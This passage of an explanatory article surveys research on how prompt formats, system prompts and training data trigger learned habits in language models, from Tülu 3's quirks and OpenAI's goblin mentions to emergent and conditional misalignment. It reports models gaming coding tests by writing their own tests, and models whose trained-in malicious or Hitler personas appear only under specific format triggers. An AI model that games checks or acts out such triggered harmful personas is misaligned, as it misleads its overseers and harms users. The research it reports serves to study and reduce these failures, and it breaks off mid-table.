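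In the mixture formula, each dataset is a subdistribution, and a format shared with the dataset is evidence that a prompt belongs to it. The resulting links are latent associations, like the one between cartoons and weapons, but they are easier to trace because post-training data is far smaller than the web and people chose what went into it.

Most companies keep their training data private, so Murray and colleagues did their tracing on Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published all the training data it used, including about 940,000 example answers.

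### Four habits of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. If a prompt contained no other clue, that word would make the coding dataset by far the most likely source.

The second habit concerns LaTeX. One maths dataset makes up 6.8% of the example answers. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of those in the other maths datasets. Even if the other maths datasets together had ten times as many prompts, about 97% of the maths prompts with LaTeX would come from this one. The assistant uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in 65% of this dataset's answers.

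Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates answers that use Python, it can write the code and then make up the result. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to maths questions from another collection, without changing the questions' meaning, Tülu 3 used the Python library SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

The third habit comes from data-extraction exercises, in which the model reads a passage and picks out a fact. These exercises use phrases such as "You will be shown" and labels such as "Context:", and they require very short answers. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without requesting short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's answers barely changed in length or accuracy, so the layout had not simply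 made the questions harder.

A company building a tool to answer questions about documents may well put the label "Context:" above the retrieved text. That label could make a model like Tülu 3 less likely to do the reasoning the user needs.

Finally, Tülu 3 denies some true facts. Its training data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to correct users' mistakes. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant corrects the user. Tülu 3 learned to respond the same way even when the premise was true. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he had not.

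Those 250 prompts are roughly one in 3,800 of the example answers. A set of 220 examples was meant to teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, but also led it to claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models. A developer who read a random sample of the data would probably miss both sets.

### Evidence from changing the training data

Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data for two of the habits they had found, because a matching pattern in the training data does not prove that the data caused the habit.

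Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with the harmless phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training answers to problems with that layout, more than 100,000 examples in all. When the researchers removed it from every example, the retrained models never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they removed it from only some examples, its frequency in the models' answers followed its frequency in the data.

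For the invention questions, they varied how many examples rejected a false invention and how many accepted a true one. Using fewer rejections or more acceptances made the models less likely to deny true facts. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so the developers could have avoided the problem while still teaching the models to reject them. Removing the larger dataset on pushing back also made the models less inclined to contradict users in general, so the habit depended partly on examples that did not share the question format.

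The evidence for the other habits is less direct. Adding LaTeX or extraction labels to a prompt shows that the format affects Tülu 3, but the researchers did not retrain the model without the datasets they suspected. The retraining they did do covered only learning from example answers, not the reinforcement learning that usually follows. They also compared Ai2's saved versions of Tülu 3 from before and after the later training stages, and found that those stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. The habits appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

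### System prompts that weaken a cue

Text placed before a question can also suppress a habit of this kind. The researchers tried several kinds of text before the invention questions, including examples of the assistant accepting true inventions, examples of it rejecting false ones, and unrelated exchanges. All of them made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true facts than when it received the question alone. Even the rejections had this effect, although they were examples of the behaviour that had caused the problem.

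This is likely because the training examples were short, isolated questions. A question that follows several other exchanges resembles them less, so the model draws on them less.

Murray and colleagues also searched for such failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts. The system prompts made failures much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them. These prompts are long and describe the intended behaviour in detail, so their instructions may have helped as well as their length.

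A system prompt can bring out or hide behaviour that a model learned from a particular training dataset. A short template that resembles the dataset may trigger that behaviour, while a long general prompt may hide it by making the whole input look unlike any training dataset.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Word order can be a cue too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In its main example, a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

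This example shows little by itself, because a model might answer "France" to almost anything that mentions Paris. The researchers therefore built a dataset of 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a city and its country or a book and its author. They divided the statements into four subject areas (places, people, organisations and creative works) and controlled the sentence patterns so that the areas shared few of them. They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, to complete the statements.

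In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of correct completions when the sentence pattern came from the right subject area. The second is the share when the pattern came from another area, for example when a statement about a country used the pattern for artistic genres.

| Wording of the statement | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
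| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

The best evidence comes from the antonyms, which reversed the meaning of the statement but kept its pattern. The models completed it as if nothing had changed. A pattern from another subject roughly halved the scores for the original wording, and larger models did no better. But nonsense sentences like the one about Paris usually failed, so a pattern is not enough by itself.

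The experiment shows that models can learn such links, but it was designed to make them useful to learn. Shaib and colleagues worded every statement neutrally to avoid revealing the subject, saying only that one thing had some relationship with another. Paris has relationships with many things, and the pattern was one of the few clues to which relationship the researchers meant. Ordinary questions usually state the relationship in words.

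They then tested models without this special training on two standard tasks. The first was judging whether a short text is positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, OLMo 2 scored 0.85 for instruction patterns it had handled correctly in their original wording and 0.48 for the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 for both groups. On the second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gaps were smaller for OLMo 2 (0.61 and 0.46) and GPT-4o (0.44 and 0.21).

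These gaps are harder to interpret. The researchers sorted the patterns by whether the model had already answered correctly with them, so some gap would appear even if certain instructions were just harder to follow. They also caution that their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these two tasks.

### Harmful behaviour behind a format

The habits described so far are mostly nuisances, but a format can also bring out harmful behaviour if harmful examples in the training data used that format.

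Research on this began with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code unasked and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The share of misaligned answers depended on the format of the prompt, rising from 20% to 65% when the researchers changed their prompts to evoke coding tasks.

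In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing in harmless data, which had seemed to be a remedy, removes the problem or only hides it. They combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix. They trained at least three models per mix to average out chance differences. They asked the models eight open questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each.

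The researchers asked the questions once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. This prompt contained no harmful requests, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it before the extra training.

Without the system prompt, the models looked safe. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. This is *conditional misalignment*, harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the misaligned training data.

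Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code can make a model worse in general, or worse only in contexts that look like the code examples. Harmless chat in the training data discourages the general change, because a model that has become worse in general predicts the chat answers badly. It discourages the context-specific change much less, because the chat contains no Python templates.

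The mixture formula explains why the template matters, but not why the answers were so varied. A model that drew only on the insecure code would write insecure code, but these models gave harmful answers on subjects the code examples did not cover. The usual explanation is that the model learned a malicious persona from the code, and the format triggers that persona rather than the insecure code.

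#### Poisonous fish recipes

The topic of a question can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The cue had broadened from fish to the sea, and the bad behaviour had spread from recipes to general advice.

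The same researchers describe an earlier experiment in which the cue was purely a matter of format. The training data included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT, but when told to use the markers, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

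#### The effect of later harmless training

Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two, at least for GPT-4o. The researchers trained the model first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misaligned answers fell almost to zero without the coding prompt and to 0.41% with it.

That is much lower than the rates for mixed data, but still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so a tester using different questions might have missed them.

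### How far this carries over to ordinary products

In these experiments, researchers planted the harmful data on purpose. Every harmful example shared a clear cue that the harmless examples lacked, which made the link easy to learn. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as a toy setting, with small-scale training on example answers and no reinforcement learning. The rates they found therefore don't indicate how often a commercial model misbehaves when a product asks for output as Python strings.

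In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which models had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. Learning to do this also made the models misaligned beyond those tasks. Chat-based safety training then removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The cue was the kind of task, and the harmful behaviour came from reinforcement learning rather than from training on harmful answers.

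The Tülu 3 findings show that such cues can also arise by accident. Nobody at Ai2 intended to link LaTeX with invented results, and fewer than 300 examples were enough to make the model deny true facts. It is still uncertain how often real training data contains groups of seriously harmful examples that share a recognisable look. A faulty batch from a single supplier would be more likely to share one than scattered errors would.

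Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a "malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model connect the bad behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it. They then tested the model with other system prompts, including two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, one about not being afraid to offend and one about reflecting a post's tone. These two lines produced especially high rates of misaligned answers in this model, but not in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

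The same words can therefore be harmless with one model and harmful with another, depending on what each has learned. This suggests that xAI's lines alone would not have produced harmful output from every model. It does not show that Grok's training contained anything like insecure code. The test also gave the model no hostile posts to imitate, whereas Grok often had them.

### Requests for JSON

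Most products contain no planted data, but many include instructions to answer in a particular format. One of the most common formats is JSON, which puts an answer in named fields that other software can read. Several recent studies tested whether such instructions make answers less accurate.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic questions, comparing free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for one of these formats was enough on its own to lower average accuracy in all six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, improved slightly on average.

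Products can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a format lowered scores less than requesting it did. Across the open-weight models, a full request with a format description and examples lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Across three models, the effect of requesting JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because both found that enforcement had a fairly small effect on Qwen3-8B, and the very large loss came from a Llama model that Lee and colleagues did not test.

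The effect of an output format also depends on how hard the task is. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that format had almost no effect on easy maths problems. On hard ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. On competition problems, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan concludes that following a format uses part of a model's capacity, and that this matters only when the task needs all of that capacity.

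Differences in the instructions may explain why Haiku's score fell sharply in Fan's study but not at all in the earlier one. Lee and colleagues required little more than a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. Fan required separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach and checked steps, and Haiku often reached the length limit before it had finished. An equally detailed instruction to answer in prose lowered its score only to 80.7%, so most of the loss came from the format.

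#### Capacity or learned habit

None of these studies was designed to show whether JSON makes a model draw on a particular part of its training data. Fan's explanation doesn't depend on that effect, since doing two things at once can be hard whatever the model has learned.

Some details are easier to explain by training than by capacity. With XML enforced, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% on maths problems, while its predecessor scored 86.7% with the same prompt. In the answer field, it wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. It did not have this trouble with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on JSON and that what it learned did not transfer to other formats. Capacity alone could not explain the difference, because XML is not that much harder than JSON.

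Answers in a fixed format also tended to be shorter, including 71% of those from the open-weight models. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format had greatly changed their length. This resembles Tülu 3's terse replies to questions laid out like data-extraction exercises. A tester with access to the training data could check whether the two have the same cause by retraining a model on JSON examples with full reasoning. If the loss of accuracy disappeared, the cause would be a habit learned from short examples, and if it remained, limited capacity would be the better explanation.

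Either way, developers can avoid much of the loss by having the model reason freely first and then convert its answer to the required format. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Requests for brevity and other house rules

Many products also tell the model to be brief. The effect on accuracy depends on the question. In *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), the testing company Giskard asked 17 models questions based partly on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. System prompts that asked for concise answers made the models up to 20% worse at resisting misinformation, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 of the models.

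The simplest explanation is that a model needs space to reject a false premise. A short question with a short answer also looks like a quiz, and quiz questions normally have true premises, so the model's association of this format with true premises could contribute. The researchers did not try to separate these explanations, which could be done by asking for an answer of the same length in a format that does not resemble a quiz, such as a brief note to an editor.

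Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that limiting large models to short answers raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points in a test of 115 problems. These were chosen from a set of 1,485 because large models had done worse on them than small ones, which Hakim attributes to needless elaboration. A new instruction has more room to help than to hurt on problems selected this way, so the result does not show that brevity improves answers in general.

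Other house rules can shorten answers even when they don't mention length. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues added trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas, to 40 requests for explanations and advice. All seven post-trained models they tested gave much less complete answers. They then tested four rules like those companies use. The table shows the change in how thoroughly the answers covered the subject, as rated by GPT-4o in comparison with unrestricted answers.

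| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No opening pleasantries | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Cautious, hedged language | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

Writing in plain language may require leaving out detail, but following the other three rules does not. The ban on openings such as "Certainly!" had the most surprising effect, reducing Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113.

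Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that post-training ties thorough answers to a particular way of writing, so a model that cannot begin in its usual way gives a much shorter kind of answer. The base versions of three of the models changed little under the trivial restrictions, and one improved slightly. This supports the argument, although the base models' answers were less thorough to begin with and had less room to decline.

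A model might also interpret a ban on pleasantries as a request for a short answer, which would be a reasonable reading of the instruction rather than a latent association. That explanation fits a ban on commas less well, yet the comma ban shortened Qwen's answers even more. The models could also write fuller answers within the rules. When the researchers had them answer freely first and then rewrite the answer without commas or without the word "the", Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length and Qwen's kept 59%.

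Losses like these are easy to miss. The quality of Llama's restricted answers seemed to fall by only 3.5% when an AI judge scored them one at a time, but the same judge rated them 23% less thorough when it compared them directly with the unrestricted answers.

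## How a style trained in one setting spreads to others

A system prompt affects a model only while it is in the input. But developers also train models with such prompts, for example to make them better at playing a persona, and training changes the model's weights. A habit learned with one prompt may then appear when that prompt is absent.

A style constraint can therefore bring out unwanted content in two ways. An instruction in the prompt triggers an association the model already has, while training under that instruction strengthens the association and may carry it into other settings. If $P_\theta(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces content $y$ for request $x$ under instruction $s$, prompting changes $s$ and training changes $\theta$.

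Comparing the model's answers before and after that training can distinguish the routes, because any increase in the style when the instruction is absent has carried over from training.

Training can also spread a character's traits without an instruction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a case in which researchers trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it belonged to the nineteenth century in other contexts too.

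### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's investigation of goblins in ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented case of the training route in a product. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

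With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

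The word "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per response under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

The concentration does not show how much of the difference the prompt caused, because people who choose a nerdy mentor may ask more often about fantasy games, and the model was also trained specifically for that persona.

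Changes between model versions are more informative. A chart from OpenAI compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in mentions | GPT-5.4 relative to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 times |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 times |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 times |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 times |
| Efficient and Professional | fell | less than 1 |

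Both versions offered the Nerdy personality, so its prompt cannot by itself explain a fortyfold rise unless OpenAI also changed the wording considerably. The ratio of Nerdy's rate to Default's grew by a factor of about 24 (39.8/1.64). If that ratio was roughly 78 with GPT-5.4, it was only about three with GPT-5.2. This estimate is rough because the figure of 78 compares Nerdy with all other responses, not only Default, but it suggests that training accounts for most of the difference. Even the earlier gap may not have come from the prompt alone, since OpenAI may already have been rewarding the habit by then.

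### The reward audit

OpenAI looked for the cause in the rewards it used in reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, the company compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

If the reward had been unrelated to creatures, it should have favoured them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creatures favoured in 16. If the 21 datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because OpenAI picked out this reward after comparing several.

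The audit also cannot show that the word "goblin" itself earned the higher scores. Answers with goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answers. The cause matters little for the spread of the habit, because a model trained on such rewards will learn to mention goblins more often either way.

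The model's first mentions of goblins may well have come from playful writing in its pretraining data. The reward does not explain them, because a model must produce a word before a reward can reinforce it.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the two words during training, both with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings.

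A word can become more common by the same factor everywhere and still appear much more often in some settings than in others. If training made the word ten times as common, a rate of 1 in 100 answers under Nerdy would become 1 in 10, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere would become 1 in 1,000. Users would notice the increase under Nerdy long before they noticed it elsewhere.

But Nerdy's lead over Default grew about 24-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, whereas equal relative growth would have kept it constant. OpenAI did not explain this discrepancy. The training samples without the Nerdy prompt may have included other playful personas, or the parallel growth may have held for only part of the training. The published figures are stronger evidence that the habit spread than they are for any estimate of how far.

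Reusing a model's answers as training data can spread a habit further. OpenAI says it rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the model then wrote more answers like them. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

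GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the style spread through training. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Users could not select the persona in GPT-5.5, so the persona's prompt could not have caused these mentions.

### OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. The company's chart shows a sharp drop at that point.

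Once OpenAI retired the persona, its prompt could no longer elicit goblins. To stop training from reinforcing them, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI relied on its instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt.

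That instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back in Codex.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some habits learned under one prompt stay with that prompt, while others spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the outcome depends on the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no other instructions. On their account, this default still influences the model's behaviour when it plays other characters. A habit therefore spreads when the training prompt calls up a persona close to the default, because training then changes the default itself, but it stays with a very different persona because training mostly changes something local to that persona.

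One of their experiments illustrates the shared influence. Using no system prompt, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them. Before this training, the model accepted none under the same prompt.

#### Measuring narrowness and distance

Zhao and colleagues measure how closely a habit stays tied to its training prompt with a quantity they call *narrowness*. In slightly simplified notation,

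$$\Delta(s) = B_s(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_s(s_i)$$

Here $B_s(s_i)$ is how often a model trained under prompt $s$ shows the habit when tested under prompt $s_i$. The formula takes the rate under the training prompt and subtracts the average rate under $n$ other prompts, none of which ask for the habit. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned them in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and an average of 50.5% with the others. The narrowness was only 9.6 percentage points, so the habit had spread widely to other prompts.

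To measure how far a prompt's persona is from the default, the researchers gave the model 10,000 pieces of web text, each preceded by the prompt. They averaged the model's activations at the end of the input and compared the result with the average obtained without a system prompt:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\big[1 - \cos(\mu_\ell(s),\, \mu_\ell(s_0))\big]$$

In this formula, $\mu_\ell(s)$ is the average for prompt $s$ at layer $\ell$, $s_0$ is the default prompt, and $L$ is a set of middle layers. The distance is zero if the two averages point in the same direction. The researchers measured the distance before training so that they could use it as a prediction.

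They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths, agreeing with a user's wrong answers, or writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Each habit had 15 training prompts, and they trained a separate copy of each model for each prompt, making 120 trained models.

Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to be narrower. Averaged over the four habits, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squared, these correlations suggest that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, not to predict a rate.

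*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* gives some independent support for measuring distance inside the model. Its experiments tested which prompts bring back a harmful habit that a model learned under one prompt. A new prompt was more likely to bring the habit back if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one the original prompt produced. Similarity in wording only partly predicted which prompts would do this.

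#### Patching the trained model

Zhao and colleagues also used a method called activation patching to find which part of the input each habit depended on. They ran a trained model but, at one layer, replaced its activations at certain positions in the text with those of the untrained model. If the habit weakened, those positions had helped to produce it.

In a comparison of token positions, narrow habits depended more on those around the system prompt, and broad habits depended more on those in the short header that marks the start of the assistant's answer. For example, in a model trained to cheat on coding tests under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the header at one middle layer reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

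The header is the same in every conversation, so a habit that depends on it can appear under any prompt. This is consistent with a shared default persona but does not prove that one exists. The header comes after the system prompt, so its activations can also contain information about the assigned persona.

#### Moving a persona closer to the default

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed a prompt's distance from the default. The researchers trained the model to answer web text under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the habits under that prompt as before.

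Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for agreeing with wrong answers, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on tests. The effect was much weaker for goblins, where narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3. Most of the goblin habit stayed with its prompt even though almost all of the distance had gone, so something other than distance must have kept it there.

### Whether the model predicts the goblins' spread

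The playful-mentor prompt is the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which allows a fairly direct test. On a simple reading, the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts that a habit learned under such a distinctive persona will mostly appear under that persona. This was true in the small model, with a narrowness of 61.9 points, but the goblin habit in OpenAI's models also appeared under other personalities.

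The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ChatGPT's habit was also narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure. Its Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at 78 times the rate of its other responses, so the gap between the two rates was almost 99% of the Nerdy rate. In one set of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, covering three training prompts, models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, a ratio of about 160. A researcher would call that habit confined, but ChatGPT gives so many answers that a 0.4% rate would still mean a very large number of them mentioned goblins.

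The Persona Hierarchy Model can also explain why a habit might spread further in later versions. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model without a system prompt to mention goblins, and then trained the same habit under other prompts, the effect of the second stage was no longer limited to the training prompt. Goblins appeared in 72.8% of answers under the training prompt and 68.0% under others, up from 40.2% and 46.4% after the first stage alone.

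Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Goblin mentions had already risen across ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, and the company kept training new models. If it reused Nerdy answers as training examples without the Nerdy prompt, it was in effect training the default persona to mention goblins, and the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts such training will spread. OpenAI has not published how it labelled those examples. This explanation was also proposed after the spread was observed, and someone who knew only the persona's distance from the default would have predicted less spread than OpenAI found.

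Goblin mentions rose most under Quirky and Friendly, the styles that seem closest to Nerdy, and fell under Efficient and Professional. This suggests a gap in the theory, because the similarity between the old setting and the new one seems to matter as well as the distance from the default. Narrowness hides these differences because it is an average over all the other prompts. Mentions may also have fallen under Efficient and Professional because those prompts discouraged whimsical metaphors.

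#### Rival explanations for spread and confinement

A simpler possibility is that a habit stays with its training prompt because the prompt never changed during training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports that training under any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep a habit from appearing without that prompt. In that case, the playful mentor prompt would have confined the goblins because it was constant, whatever its persona.

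Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the answer. They trained Llama to give risky financial advice under different fixed prompts and measured harmful answers on other subjects. Narrowness, or how well the prompt confined the behaviour, was 8.2 points for an arbitrary session number, 11.4 for a random code and 39.3 for a prompt telling the model it was a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy. If any constant text worked equally well, the session number should have confined the behaviour as well as the persona did. But the experiment included only one persona, so a fuller comparison would need several.

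A habit may also be less likely to spread if the training prompt asks for it, as in inoculation prompting. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt that told it always to speak Spanish but didn't ask for capitals. Without the prompt, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

The published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language but not for goblins, so this explanation correctly predicts that goblins would spread and the rest of the persona would not. It fits the small model less well, because the playful-mentor prompt did not ask for goblins either, yet goblins did not spread beyond it. The outcome probably depends on several things, including the prompt, the model's earlier training and how developers reuse its answers.

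### Keeping a trained habit in one setting

Results from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, suggest that training more gently limits such spread mainly by weakening the trained behaviour itself. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. The more strongly a model had learned the behaviour in the training subject, the more often the behaviour appeared in other subjects, and this relationship was similar across most of the models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalty on large weights affected both how strongly models learned the behaviour and how often it appeared elsewhere, but not the relationship between the two.

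Restricting training to the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to new subjects, even when the model showed the behaviour just as strongly in the training subject, provided it had learned the behaviour well. The restriction made little difference to flattery, which spread almost completely to new subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues tested spread between subjects, not between system prompts, so a developer cannot assume the same results for a persona.

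Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy aimed at prompts, *persona-preserving regularisation*. It adds a penalty when training changes how the model answers without a system prompt:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x_i, s_0)\,\|\,P_\theta(y \mid x_i, s_0)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the model has learned the new task under its training prompt. The second compares the original model $P_{\text{orig}}$ with the model in training $P_\theta$ on the same $N$ requests, both under the default $s_0$. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two models give every possible answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities become more different.

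When researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Although the penalty covered only the default setting, it also reduced goblin mentions under personas that were not included in training, as one would expect if those personas shared something with the default.

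A variant for reinforcement learning did more than confine the behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model earn full marks by writing its own test. The table shows correct solutions under a prompt describing an expert programmer, and cheating under both that prompt and one that forbade cheating.

| Training | Correct, programmer prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it |
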